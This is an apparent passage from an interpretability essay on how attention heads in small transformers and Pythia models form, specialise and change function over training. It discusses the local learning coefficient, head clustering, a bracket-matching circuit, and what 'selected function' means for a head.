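The studies so far look for heads of a known type. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, instead followed a number that doesn't depend on what the head attends to or writes. They vary one head's weights around their current values $w^*$, hold the rest of the model fixed, and measure how much the loss $\ell$ rises on average:

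$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)\right)$$

The average counts nearby weights more heavily when their loss is low, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss affects this weighting, and $n$ is the number of samples. If many changes to the head hardly affect the loss, $\hat\lambda$ is low, and the head is simple in the sense that we could describe it without specifying its weights precisely.

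In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, a standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by how $\hat\lambda$ changed during training. The clusters matched types that Wang and colleagues had assigned by other means: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that had memorised common sequences of tokens. In the second layer, $\hat\lambda$ was higher for heads that had memorised more sequences and lower for heads that followed a simple rule.

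The method also helped them find a circuit nobody had described. Early in training, one first-layer head mostly helped to predict simple sequences. Later it began to support a second-layer head that matches brackets, and path patching confirmed that matching nested brackets had come to depend on the connection between the two heads.

Because the clustering used no labels, the match is independent evidence that the types are real divisions among the heads. But $\hat\lambda$ measures complexity, so two heads that perform different operations of similar complexity might have the same curve. The estimate also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the values more than the values themselves.

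### Could a training history give a head a selected function?

A selected function is an effect that explains why training gave a head its weights. The timing of a head's formation isn't enough to identify its selected function, since the head might form alongside an improvement that something else caused. Ablating the head while it is forming gives better evidence, because it shows that the head was already reducing the loss. Clamping gives stronger evidence still, because it changes how much a training step can reduce the loss and shows how learning responds.

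A direct test would be to block one effect of a head throughout training. If we stopped a head's copied token from reaching the output and the head never developed the induction pattern, that would be good evidence that it normally develops the pattern because copying reduces the loss. Singh and colleagues' tools seem well suited to this test in small models. For large models, the available training histories are mostly correlational.

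Competition between heads also bears on whether gradient descent counts as selection. Several heads in a single network can reduce the same error, and the more one head reduces it, the less remains for the others to reduce. This is closer to selection, though heads don't reproduce or die out.

A head's function can change during training. Training first shaped three heads in Pythia 1B for induction, but by the end they had become attention sinks and contributed nothing to induction. If a head's selected function depended on its origin, these heads would still be "for" induction. It makes more sense to base the function on the effects that have recently kept the weights as they are.

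### Same function, different heads

When a function persists across checkpoints but the heads that perform it change, each checkpoint has its own mechanism, made of particular heads. The checkpoints share a *kind* of mechanism, which we define by its steps and how they depend on one another. Similarly, a heart keeps pumping by the same mechanism while the body replaces its molecules, and two people's hearts work the same way without sharing any parts.

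The more abstract a description is, the less we learn from finding that it also fits another training run. "The model completes names correctly" is true of every competent model and describes no mechanism. "One group of heads marks the repeated name, and another uses the mark to avoid it" describes intermediate steps that we can look for and fail to find. A description that also specifies which type of head does the marking doesn't fit every Pythia model, since some use duplicate-token heads and one doesn't.

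The evidence for the middle description could be stronger. The experiment that separated the position signal from the word signal in GPT-2 small could be repeated across checkpoints and seeds. This would show whether successive sets of heads pass on the same information in the same proportions or only occupy the same places in the circuit diagram.

A claim about what a particular head does should specify the point in training as well as the model. In Pythia-160M, for example, head 6 in layer 4 was a name mover from about 4 billion to 30 billion tokens of training. A researcher using that head to monitor the model would have lost the signal after that, and could not have noticed from the model's answers, which did not change.
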